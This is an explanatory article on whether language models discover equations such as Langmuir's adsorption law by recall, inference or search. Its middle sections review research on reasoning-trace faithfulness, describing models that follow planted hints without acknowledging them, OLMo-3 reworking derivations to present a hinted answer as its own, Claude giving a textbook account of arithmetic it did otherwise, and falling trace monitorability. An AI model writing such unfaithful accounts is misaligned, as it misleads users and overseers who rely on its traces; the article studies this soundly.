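# Recall or reasoning in language models' discovery of scientific equations, and what their reasoning traces show

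## What equation discovery is, and what could explain success at it

Equation discovery, or symbolic regression, is the task of finding a formula that fits a set of measurements without choosing the formula's form in advance. In ordinary regression, the analyst chooses the form, such as a straight line, and a program calculates the slope and intercept. For decades, equation discovery programs have searched for the form as well, many by varying formulas at random and keeping the ones that fit. More recently, researchers have given the task to large language models. Many of the formulas used as tests appear in textbooks and on Wikipedia, and so in the models' training text. A model may therefore produce the right formula by recalling it, with little use of the data. Older programs mostly did not have this problem.

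One example of equation discovery comes from adsorption, in which gas molecules stick to a solid surface. More molecules stick as the pressure rises, and chemists call the amount held on the surface the loading. In *AI Descartes*, Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2021) took ten of Irving Langmuir's published measurements for methane on mica at 90 kelvin and asked a program for a formula giving the loading q as a function of the pressure p. Five of the ten measurements are below, next to the values from Langmuir's own formula.

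| Pressure p | Measured loading q | Langmuir's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 30.6 | 26.8 |
| 8.0 | 52.7 | 53.3 |
| 17.3 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| 45.0 | 90.2 | 91.3 |
| 122.0 | 104.0 | 101.1 |

The loading climbs quickly and then levels off. Langmuir's formula for this is q = c₁p/(c₂ + p), which he derived by assuming that the surface has a fixed number of sites, each with room for one molecule. Molecules land at a rate proportional to the pressure and to the number of free sites, and they leave at a rate proportional to the number of occupied sites. Setting the two rates equal and solving for the number of occupied sites gives the formula. For the methane data, c₁, the loading of a full surface, is about 108, and c₂, the pressure at which half the sites are occupied, is about 8.2.

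### Proposing forms and fitting constants

The form of an equation is its structure with the numbers left blank, here c₁p/(c₂ + p). The constants are the numbers that fill the blanks. A different gas on a different surface would have different constants but could have the same form. Two expressions that look different can share a form. For example, x + c and x − c have the same form before c is fitted, because c may turn out to be negative.

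Fitting constants to a known form is routine numerical work, but finding the form is hard because there are so many possibilities. Cornelio and colleagues counted the expression trees, or skeletons of operations, that their solver could build from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. There were 60 with a maximum depth of three, 4,485 with a depth of four and more than ten million with a depth of five. These counts don't include the choice of variables and powers at the ends of the branches. A language model may shorten the search. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review, describes the model as proposing structures that suit the scientific context, whereas other methods search blindly through expression trees.

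Equation discovery with language models usually runs in a loop. In *In Context Learning and Reasoning for Symbolic Regression with Large Language Models*, Sharlin and Josephson (2024) first asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for complete formulas, including constants. The model wrote correct curve-fitting code, but the constants it reported differed from those the code produced when they ran it. In the loop they adopted instead, the model suggests three forms without numbers, an ordinary numerical program fits the constants of each, and a script records how well each form fits and how long it is. The better forms go into the next prompt, with a request to improve on them.

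*LLM-SR* (Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues, 2024) uses the same division and has the model write each form as a short Python function. It asks for four functions at a time, stores the high-scoring ones and shows the model two of them in each new prompt. A run lasts about 2,500 rounds and produces some 10,000 candidates.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a benchmark built on existing scientific data, found that models do not reliably select the best laws they generate, which is another reason to leave the scoring to ordinary code.

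### How researchers score a formula

The commonest measure of fit is the normalized mean squared error:

NMSE = Σ(ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a measured value, ŷᵢ is the formula's value at the same point, and ȳ is the average of the measured values. A perfect fit scores 0, and a formula that does no better than always predicting the average scores 1. Langmuir's own formula scores about 0.011 on his ten methane points.

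A formula can fit the data with low error and still have the wrong form. For the methane data, one candidate that Cornelio and colleagues' solver returned was q = (8.86p + 13.9)/(0.0787p + 1). Its NMSE on the same ten points works out to 0.0027, a quarter of Langmuir's, but it predicts a loading of 13.9 at zero pressure, when there is no methane to cover the mica. *Incorporating Background Knowledge in Symbolic Regression using a Computer Algebra System* (Fox, Tran and colleagues, 2023) reports the same kind of formula for isobutane data. It was half as long as the accepted equation and matched the measurements about as well, but it was wrong near zero pressure.

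For this reason, researchers also test a formula outside the range of the data used to fit it, where its error can be much larger. In Shojaee and colleagues' comparison on a simulated problem about the growth of *E. coli* bacteria, PySR, a widely used program without a language model, had an NMSE of 0.038 inside the fitted range and 1.01 outside it. LLM-SR, with the open model Mixtral, had an NMSE of 0.0026 inside and 0.0037 outside.

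Symbolic accuracy measures form directly, as the share of tasks in which the proposed formula has the same form as the true one. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, uses a language model, GPT-4o, to compare the two formulas after removing their constants. Two of the benchmark's authors checked 130 problems by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 94.6% of them. The benchmark also reports accuracy to a tolerance, which counts a formula as correct only if its worst relative error stays under a limit such as 10%. With a 10% limit, Langmuir's formula would fail this test on the ten methane points because it is 12.6% off at the lowest pressure, while the formula that predicts methane on the surface of an evacuated vessel would pass.

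None of these measures bears on where a formula came from. One recited from a textbook can get full marks on all of them.

### Recall, inference and search

A correct answer could come from recall, inference or search. In recall, the model produces the equation because it was in the training text. In inference, the model arrives at the equation because of the data, so different data would have led to a different equation. In search, the loop tries many forms, fits them all and keeps the best, which requires no understanding from whatever proposes the forms.

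Search alone could plausibly explain success even on famous laws. Cornelio and colleagues' solver found Langmuir's form in the methane data without a language model, in a 20-minute run on 45 processor cores. Fox and colleagues tested two programs without language models on the methane data and a similar nitrogen dataset. The Bayesian Machine Scientist, which samples formulas according to their probability given the data, found Langmuir's form in both datasets, while PySR, working from the data alone, found it in neither.

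Recall comes in different sizes, and it matters which one is at issue:

- A model can recall the whole formula, such as Langmuir's.
- It can recall the standard list of candidates for a field. Fox and colleagues print such a list for adsorption: the equations of Langmuir, Freundlich, Sips and BET (Brunauer, Emmett and Teller), and a "dual-site" version of Langmuir's that adds two copies of it together.
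- It can recall only building blocks, such as powers, exponentials and ratios, and the habit of using them for certain jobs.

It is hard to fault a model for the last of these. LLM-SRBench includes an invented term for the rate of a chemical reaction at concentration A, kA²/(1 + βA⁴), because it is not standard in reaction kinetics. But the term is a ratio of powers, and anyone who has seen a few saturation laws has seen similar expressions. Methods that don't use language models can also borrow from known formulas. The original version of the Bayesian Machine Scientist, for example, favors formulas whose mix of operations resembles that of 4,080 expressions from Wikipedia.

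The explanations can also combine. Suppose a model sees the words "pressure" and "loading", recalls the five adsorption equations and proposes all of them, and the numerical program then fits each one to the table. The fit quickly rules out Freundlich's equation, a simple power law c₁p^c₂, under which every threefold rise in pressure would raise the loading by the same percentage. In the table, the loading rises by 72% when the pressure goes from 2.7 to 8.0 but by only 15% when it goes from 45 to 122, though both increases in pressure are nearly threefold. Langmuir's form does fit. The model recalled the candidates and the fitting program chose among them using the data, so this is recall followed by a very short search. If the model itself had noticed the loading levelling off and proposed only Langmuir's form, it would have reached the same final answer with some inference as well as recall.

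### What each explanation predicts

To tell them apart, one has to change the problem in a way that makes the explanations disagree. Four changes do this.

| Change | If recall | If inference | If search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the data | The formula still appears | No basis for an answer | Nothing to score |
| Hide the names | The cue is gone | The numbers still point to the form | The scores still work |
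| Alter the law | The published form appears, and is wrong | The answer follows the altered data | The answer follows the altered data |
| Use a law newer than the training text | The whole formula is unavailable | Little changes | Little changes |

The entries under recall assume that the model recalls the whole formula, and they hold less strongly if it recalls something smaller. Even without the data, a model that knows the adsorption list can offer Langmuir's form as one of several guesses, and if the prompt allows three guesses, that may count as a success. A fair comparison therefore needs the model's score without data, a baseline that LLM-SRBench includes.

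Semantic blinding means hiding the names of the variables and the subject of the data, for example by calling the pressure x₁ and the loading y and not mentioning adsorption. *LLM-ACES* (2026) does this to a set of equations for systems that change over time, arguing that it prevents leakage through variable names while preserving the structure of the numbers. But if a model does worse under blinding, it may have lost either a cue for recalling the equation or knowledge that helps it reason. A chemist who knows that x₁ is a pressure also knows that the curve must pass through zero, and would reason less well without that knowledge. LLM-SR did considerably worse on an oscillator problem when Shojaee and colleagues removed the problem description. They had made up the oscillator's equation, so the model can hardly have lost the ability to recite it. It presumably lost a hint about which building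 blocks to try. A model may also still recall an equation under blinding, since some data sets, such as the orbital periods of the planets, are recognizable from their numbers.

Altering a known law makes for a cleaner test. For example, a table could be generated from q = c₁p/(c₂ + p^1.5), under which the loading rises to a peak and then falls. A model that answers with Langmuir's equation, under which loading never falls, is reciting a known law rather than fitting the data. NewtonBench applies this idea to well-known laws from 12 areas of physics, with 324 tasks according to *DiscoverPhysics* (2026). A correct answer on an altered law rules out recitation of the original, but the model may still have recalled the original, which the loop then corrected.

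The test with a new law depends on the model's knowledge cutoff, the stated date of the latest text in its training data. Sharlin and Josephson call a law that is unpublished, or published after that date, a true blind test. Such a test rules out recall of the whole formula if the stated cutoff is right and no earlier paper contained the law in other notation. The model can still draw on the field's standard list and the building blocks.

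The last two columns of the table are nearly the same because inference and search both follow the data, so none of the four changes separates them well. A better test is to compare a language model with a program that doesn't use one on the same problem, taking into account how many candidates each tries. LLM-SR tries about 10,000, far fewer than the more than two million iterations that Shojaee and colleagues allowed its rivals. That is still a search, and much of LLM-SR's accuracy comes from the loop. On the made-up oscillator, LLM-SR with GPT-3.5 reached an NMSE of 0.0000002 within the fitted range. The NMSE was 0.10 without the repeated rounds of feedback, and 0.38 when the model had to supply the constants as well as the form.

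### The reasoning trace

Many models write out text before they answer. This text is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, or a scratchpad when the prompt asks for it in a marked space. It looks like more direct evidence than the tests above, because a trace can be read for each answer, while altered laws show what a model does over many problems that someone first has to build. Recall seems the natural explanation if the model names a law before analyzing the numbers, and inference seems the natural explanation if it writes that the loading levels off and then proposes a ratio.

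Sharlin and Josephson had GPT-4 write a scratchpad and used it in this way, partly to reveal leakage, and pointed out that LLM-SR had no scratchpad. They wrote that how far its success was due to prior exposure to similar questions "remains unclear without a scratchpad". This assumes that a scratchpad would have made it clear, which depends on the trace's faithfulness, or how accurately it reports what produced the answer. The loading in the methane table does level off, so a model that had recalled Langmuir's equation from the word "adsorption" could write down that observation just as well as one that had worked from the numbers.

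## Whether a reasoning trace reports what produced the answer

Reading a trace can't settle whether it is faithful, because it would have to be compared with a vast amount of arithmetic inside the model. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by adding something to the prompt that will sway some of the answers and checking whether the trace mentions it.

### Planting a hint

The usual test puts the same multiple-choice question to a model twice. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 models with openly available weights, in four steps:

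1. The model answers the question without a hint. Say it picks B.
2. The model answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, say D. One of Young's hints credits the wrong option to a Stanford professor.
3. If the answer has moved from B to D, the case counts as influenced. All other cases drop out.
4. Another language model reads the trace of each influenced case and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

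The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint. At a rate of 25%, three out of four of these traces leave out a hint that changed the answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. By Young's account, they put biases into the prompt, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the worked examples so that the positions of the right answers followed a pattern. The models' answers followed the biases, but their explanations never mentioned the biases. Also in 2023, Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited the trace itself and checked whether the answer changed, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

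In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces before answering. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used exam questions from two standard collections, MMLU and GPQA, and six kinds of hint: an expert's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, an answer key in the question's metadata, the answer a grading program expects, an answer obtained by unauthorized access, and a visual pattern in the options. Young reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed derivation is not a reliable sign that the model did the work it describes.

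Young reused the six kinds of hint and found higher rates of acknowledgement, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The rates also depend on the method of judging. Young scored the same 10,276 cases in which a hint influenced the answer in two ways. One used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and the other used a keyword search, followed by a panel of three other models for the cases without a match.

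| Hint | Influenced cases | Acknowledged, per Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, per keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grading program's expected answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion, probably because the two methods apply different standards. The keyword search accepts any trace with a phrase such as "the professor believes", whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. A search for the names of laws in traces about equations would have the same problem. It would count a trace containing the word "Langmuir" as an admission of recall, even if the trace presented the formula as a conclusion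 from the data.

Step 3 also has a weakness, because a model that wavers between options may choose D by chance. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to write more faithful traces, reduces this risk by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted wrong answer by chance, and by keeping only questions that the model first answered correctly.

The test can also miss an influence. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how far a hint moves the probability of an answer, by putting each question to three small models 200 to 500 times with and without the hint. They found that a hint adds a roughly constant amount Δ to the log-odds of the answer it points to:

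log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + Δ

Here p is the probability of that answer without the hint and p′ the probability with it. The average shift stayed nearly flat for p between 0.1 and 0.9. To take an invented value, a Δ of 2 would raise a probability of 10% to 45% and one of 90% to 98.5%. The push is equally strong in both cases, but in the second the model would nearly always have given that answer anyway, so there is hardly ever a change for the hint test to catch. A remembered equation that also fits the data is in that position. It may be doing much of the work, yet the answer would look the same without it. (The title refers to hints of the form "my dog thinks the answer is C", which moved the models about as far as a friend's opinion did.)

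All of these cues are in the prompt, where the model can quote them. A remembered equation comes from training, and the model may have no comparable record of its source. The closest evidence is Cornish and Rogers's study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. According to Young, the model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A correctly remembered law is a helpful cue, so if memory works similarly, traces will seldom mention recall when it led to the right equation.

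### Cues that take work to use

A model can adopt the professor's answer without writing any reasoning steps, but it may not be able to do this with a hint it first has to decode. A language model produces each word, or piece of a word, in one pass through its network, which allows only a limited amount of calculation. If decoding the hint takes more than that, the model has to write intermediate results in the trace. Scott Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and supported it with tests on Google's Gemini models.

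*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It tested each model on 60 graduate-level science questions that the model could answer without help. The simple hint was a wrong option in a tag next to the question. The complex hint hid the wrong option in a small calculation such as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and gives option C.

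They then measured how often a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, and subtracted how often it chose that option with no hint. For simple hints the result was positive in all eleven models, from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints it fell close to zero in most models. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 0.17, though it received a different kind of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always showed the calculation. The experiment doesn't show whether the other models ignored the complex hints because they couldn't decode them or because working through them made the models less likely to follow them.

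Proposing q = c₁p/(c₂ + p) on seeing the words "pressure" and "loading" is much more like following a simple hint than a complex one. It takes no intermediate steps, so a model can recall the equation without saying so in the trace. Comparing the rise in loading at low and at high pressure takes arithmetic, which a model may need to write down. A trace is therefore better evidence of whether the model worked from the data than of whether it remembered the equation. If a trace contains no numerical work, that counts against the model having inferred the equation from the data.

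How strongly this evidence counts depends on the model, since some can do more without writing than others. Dhoot and colleagues also had the models decode hints containing products of numbers with three to five digits. Being able to write first raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points but Opus 4.8's by at most 12, so Opus 4.8 could work out most of these products without writing. Models usually showed their work even when they didn't need to. The rate of following a hint without mentioning it was at most 30% for every combination of model and puzzle. Dhoot and colleagues conjecture that training has made this a habit and warn that different training could remove it.

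They also tested how the habit changes during training, using saved versions of the open model OLMo-3 on 100 exam questions with simple hints. After training on worked examples, the model followed 19% of the hints and concealed 43% of those. In its traces, it often reached the right answer, noted the conflict with the planted one and openly switched, in one case writing "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, which used pairs of better and worse responses, it followed fewer hints, 15%, but concealed 57% of them. When it followed one, it tended to rework its derivation until it reached the planted answer, then present that answer as its own finding. This is a single model family, but a recalled equation would be hardest to spot in a model that behaved this way.

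### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can also check a model's account of its work by examining its computation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in a study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for research on model internals. They split the model's internal activity into "features", each of which responds to something recognizable, such as a number ending in 6, and mapped which features drive which others. To test a map, they suppressed a feature and checked whether the output changed as the map predicted.

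When Claude adds 36 and 59, two sets of features work in parallel. One estimates the sum at around 92. The other determines only the last digit, using the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the two results give 95.

When the researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but the map for the answer showed the same two paths as before. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), gives a likely reason. Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to develop its own methods for doing arithmetic in its head.

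Claude gave this explanation after it had answered in one word, so it isn't a reasoning trace in the sense used here. The study also includes examples of reasoning traces. In one, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and the features showed it computing the square root of 64, in agreement with its trace. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, a calculation it can't do directly. The prompt suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude wrote down 0.8 for the cosine, which is 4 divided by 5, and continued as though it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the trace changed to end at those answers, while the square-root trace reached 8 whatever they suggested.

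A model could treat an equation in the same way, starting from a remembered form and choosing observations that lead to it. It is hard to establish with this method whether models do so. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the features for a prompt of tens of words. A table of measurements followed by pages of reasoning is far longer. The researchers also chose examples where they had a clear guess about what they would find, so the study shows that such traces exist but not how common they are.

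### Traces with mistakes in them, or no meaning

Models often do better when they write out a trace before answering. The steps in the trace may produce the improvement, in which case the trace would be a good record of how the model reached its answer. But the extra text might help in another way, such as by giving the model more computation before it answers.

Lanham and colleagues tested this on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They changed the traces in four ways:

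- They cut the trace short and asked for the answer at once.
- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the trace with rows of dots.
- They had a model reword the trace without seeing the question.

The dots didn't improve accuracy on any of the eight sets, so for this model extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit. Rewording the trace barely reduced accuracy, so the benefit didn't depend on information hidden in the exact choice of words. That leaves the trace's content, whose effect varied widely between tasks. On algebra word problems, where the trace raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, it changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of easier science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time, so the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote any reasons.

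The gain in accuracy poorly predicted how much the model used its trace. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, accuracy rose by only one point, but cutting or corrupting the trace changed more answers than on any other set except algebra. Lanham and colleagues also found that a smaller, 13-billion-parameter model relied on its trace more than the large one did on seven of the eight sets. They suggest that a model relies less on its trace when it can already answer confidently.

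Other researchers have altered the traces used in training. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), models trained on problems paired with traces from other problems produced invalid traces themselves, yet solved more problems than models trained on correct traces. *Position* (2025), which argues against calling such traces reasoning, reports a similar result in question answering, where training on incorrect traces gave better answers than training on correct ones. It also cites Dualformer, a model trained on records of a search procedure with steps removed at random.

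These experiments show that a trace can improve answers without being a valid argument for them, but not that this is usual. The models in *Beyond Semantics* had learned from traces that had nothing to do with the problem, so their training did little to make their own traces relevant. Lanham and colleagues tested a general-purpose assistant on traces it had written itself, and on some tasks a single planted mistake changed the answer.

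*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes the main reply, made by Emmons and colleagues among others, that a trace tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. But it also cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and Levy and colleagues, who proposed treating a trace as a place where the model stores intermediate results, which need not explain anything to a reader. On that view, the model could need the numbers in a trace to reach its answer even if the sentences around them are unreliable.

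*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) turns the idea of needing the trace into a measurable quantity. Call the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning the prompt affects the answer only by way of the trace, P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning there is also a shortcut straight from P to A. Without a shortcut, someone who has read the trace learns nothing more about the answer by reading the prompt as well, which in the notation of information theory is

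I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

For equations, this condition is easier to meet than it looks. A model that recalls Langmuir's formula will usually write it somewhere in its trace and then copy it into the answer. A reader could then predict the answer from the trace alone, and deleting the formula from the trace would probably change the answer. By these measures the model relied on its trace. But the measures cover only the step from trace to answer, and recall and inference differ in how the formula got into the trace. Altering the law behind the data tests that earlier step without requiring trust in anything the model wrote.

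*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one intermediate step of a trace at a time, at various positions, and discards everything after it, to find where the text most influences the answer. In equation discovery, this method could show whether an observation such as "the loading levels off" affects the equation a model proposes. If the model still proposes Langmuir's form after someone changes that sentence to "the loading keeps rising", the observation probably didn't influence its answer.

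### Long traces from scientific agents

The experiments so far mostly use questions with short, fixed answers. Scientific work takes longer, and when a model uses tools over many steps, its trace also records real events, such as an experiment it ordered and the result. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 such runs in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, and the tasks came from eight domains, including molecular simulation, circuit inference and identifying ions in solution. One series of tasks ran from measuring friction to rediscovering a power law, which is a form of equation discovery.

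The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step of a trace as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and mark which steps depended on which. They then counted how often certain patterns appeared.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never changes its beliefs | 71% |
| The agent gathers a result and goes on without using it | 68% |
| The agent forms a hypothesis from evidence | 65% |
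| The agent states a hypothesis and doesn't test it | 53% |
| The agent changes its mind after a contrary result | 26% |
| The agent brings several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The rate of unused evidence was lower in tasks that called for testing hypotheses than in routine procedures, but it was still 60%, compared with 82%. If these figures carry over to equation discovery, many agents will look at the data once, form an idea and then pay little attention to anything that contradicts it. They could still have inferred the idea from that first look, but a model that recalls a law from the variable names and keeps to it would leave much the same trace.

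The labels alone are too weak to support Ríos-García and colleagues' conclusion that the way these agents work cannot justify the scientific knowledge they produce. The hint tests show that models leave out influences on their answers, so an agent may take a result into account without writing that it did. One of the three models studied also did the labelling.

In the same paper, Ríos-García and colleagues ran a further experiment, which doesn't depend on the labels. They started some agents with part of the trace from an earlier, successful run. In tasks such as building a machine-learning model to predict a property, one or two good steps were enough to raise performance. In working out molecular structures from spectra or identifying ions, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful trace, which may already have contained much of the answer. The agents evidently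 couldn't complete a well-begun investigation on these tasks, which is consistent with the labels. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### What a named law is worth as evidence

Suppose a model has found the right equation and its trace names a known law. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much the name should shift our opinion. The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements of equation discovery.

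Start at even odds between recall and inference. Assume that a model which recalled the equation names the law in 25% of cases, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints. Assume that a model which inferred the equation names a law in 2% of cases. If the trace names a law, the probability of recall is

(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.93

If it doesn't, the probability is

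(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.43

If a trace names a known law, the model very likely recalled it. If the trace doesn't name one, the probability of recall hardly changes, because models that recall a law usually leave it unnamed. The acknowledgement rate mainly affects how strongly the absence of a name counts against recall. At a rate of 90%, about that of the most faithful model in Young's study, a trace that named no law would lower the probability of recall to 9%.

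The 2% is the weaker assumption. A model that derives q = c₁p/(c₂ + p) from the data may well recognize the equation, as a chemist would, and write that it is Langmuir's. If it does so half the time, the probability of recall when the trace names the law is only 33%, and a trace that doesn't name the law becomes slight evidence for recall.

| Law named after recall | Law named after inference | Chance of recall if named | Chance of recall if not named |
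|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 93% | 43% |
| 90% | 2% | 98% | 9% |
| 25% | 50% | 33% | 60% |

So when a model names a law in its trace, the name's position relative to the analysis of the data is more informative than the name alone. A model can't recognize an equation it hasn't yet found, so the first row is the better guide if the name comes before any work on the numbers, and the third row is if the name comes only after that work.

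Even a model that names a law early in its trace may have inferred it from a pattern in the data, because it processes the whole prompt before writing the first word. This is more plausible when the pattern is obvious than when finding it takes a long calculation. Naming the law late doesn't prove that the model derived it either, since OLMo-3 sometimes built a derivation towards an answer it had taken from a hint. If the model had to write down its first guess before seeing the data, a law named in that guess couldn't have come from the numbers.

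### When readers see only a summary

Where a law's name appears in a trace is useful only to someone who can see the whole trace. Several developers now show users only a summary, which may leave out a passing mention of a law or move it to the end, where it reads like a conclusion.

Some evidence shows how much can be lost between the trace and what users read. In a keyword count across his 12 models, Young found words connected with the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Summaries of the trace may preserve more than final answers, which aren't meant to summarize it. But the figures are a reason for caution about asking a model with a hidden trace for a scratchpad in its reply as a workaround. The model would write that scratchpad after its hidden reasoning, as part of the answer, where acknowledgements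 are rarer.

Access to the full trace may also become less useful as models change. In the model card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model's traces are substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Studies that depend on the order of events in a trace are most practical with models that expose the full trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) lists several such models, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and the OLMo-Think family.

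## The Feynman equations and the benchmark built to replace them

Researchers can also study recall without reading traces, by comparing a model's results on famous equations with its results on equations it is unlikely to have memorized. The famous ones usually come from the Feynman set, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark introduced in 2020 along with a program called AI Feynman. The set consists of physics equations from Richard Feynman's lectures, each with a table of numbers that fit it. Different versions contain 100 to 120 equations.

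The fame of the Feynman equations matters only for methods that use a language model, and researchers testing these methods give the model a further clue to each equation. The original set doesn't describe the problems, but methods such as LLM-SR need a description, so the prompt explains what each variable means. That explanation may be enough for the model to identify the law.

One of the equations gives the intensity of light where two beams overlap:

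I = I₁ + I₂ + 2√(I₁I₂) cos δ

I₁ and I₂ are the intensities of the two beams, and δ is their phase difference, or how far one wave lags behind the other. In the LLM-SR paper, Shojaee and colleagues print the answer that GPT-3.5 gave on its first attempt. In ordinary notation it is

I = c₀√(I₁I₂) cos δ + c₁I₁ + c₂I₂ + c₃

With c₀ = 2, c₁ = c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 0, this is the textbook equation. GPT-3.5 can't have inferred it from the data, because LLM-SR's prompts contain no measurements. They contain the description, the code that scores a formula and some earlier formulas. At this point the only earlier formula was a weighted sum of the three variables. A physicist could derive the equation from the description by adding two waves, but GPT-3.5 answered with a single line of code and no working, so it more likely recalled the equation than derived it.

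### Low perplexity and fast success

To find out whether this was typical, Shojaee and colleagues looked for two signs of recall in models that were current in 2024. One was low perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here xᵢ is the i-th of the N tokens (words, symbols or pieces of words) in the equation, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token, given the problem description and the tokens before it. The perplexity would be 2 if the model gave every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gave every token a probability of one tenth. An equation the model had memorized would have a perplexity close to 1.

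Under Mixtral, the median perplexity of the Feynman equations was clearly lower than that of three equations Shojaee and colleagues had made up, two for oscillators and one for the growth of *E. coli*. Memorized text has low perplexity, but so does any text that follows familiar patterns, and the invented equations don't. The one for *E. coli* describes the effect of temperature T as

tanh(k(T − x₀)) / (1 + c(T − x_d)⁴)

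which Shojaee and colleagues chose partly because such expressions are rare in microbiology. Mixtral would find this more surprising than a conventional formula whether or not it had memorized the conventional one. Ordinary-looking equations that nobody had published would have made a better comparison.

The other sign was how quickly the error fell. With GPT-3.5, LLM-SR reached a low error on the Feynman problems in fewer than 20 rounds, and often in the first one. At four formulas a round, that is fewer than 80 of the roughly 10,000 candidates in a full run. The error fell much more gradually on the invented problems.

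An easy equation would produce the same quick drop. Almost any search will find the product of two variables within 80 attempts. Success in the first round is better evidence of recall than success by the twentieth, when the loop has already scored dozens of formulas against the data and shown the model some of the best. First-round success is stronger evidence still if the formula is unusual. GPT-3.5 also got the law of refraction on its first attempt, in the form θ₁ = arcsin(n sin θ₂), and few guesses would include an arcsine. A more direct method is to ask the model for each formula before showing it any data.

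### Hiding the names

*LLM-ACES*, from June 2026, repeats the comparison with a newer model, Qwen3-32B. The model proposed formulas for 100 rounds, and each prompt included the best formula so far and its error. It exactly recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations. It also recovered 17 of the 63 systems in ODEBench, a collection of equations from physics, mathematics and biology that describe how quantities change over time. On both sets, the error fell almost to zero within a few rounds.

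The researchers then applied semantic blinding to ODEBench, replacing all names with labels such as x₀ and x₁. With these labels, Qwen3-32B recovered only 2 of the 63 systems, and its error leveled off at an NMSE of around 0.0001.

*LLM-ACES* interprets this as evidence that the model had been recalling the equations. At least 15 of the 17 recoveries depended on the names, but names also help a model reason, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to lost recall. An NMSE of 0.0001 means that a formula accounts for 99.99% of the variation in the data, so Qwen3-32B could still find formulas that fit closely, but it could seldom find the right form. A search would produce this result if it had lost its source of good candidates, whether that source was memory of the exact equation or general knowledge of the field.

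The researchers didn't report an anonymous version of the Feynman set, so it is unclear how many of those 31 recoveries depended on names. Even with the names, Qwen3-32B missed the exact form of 89 equations, so it can't have been reciting the whole set.

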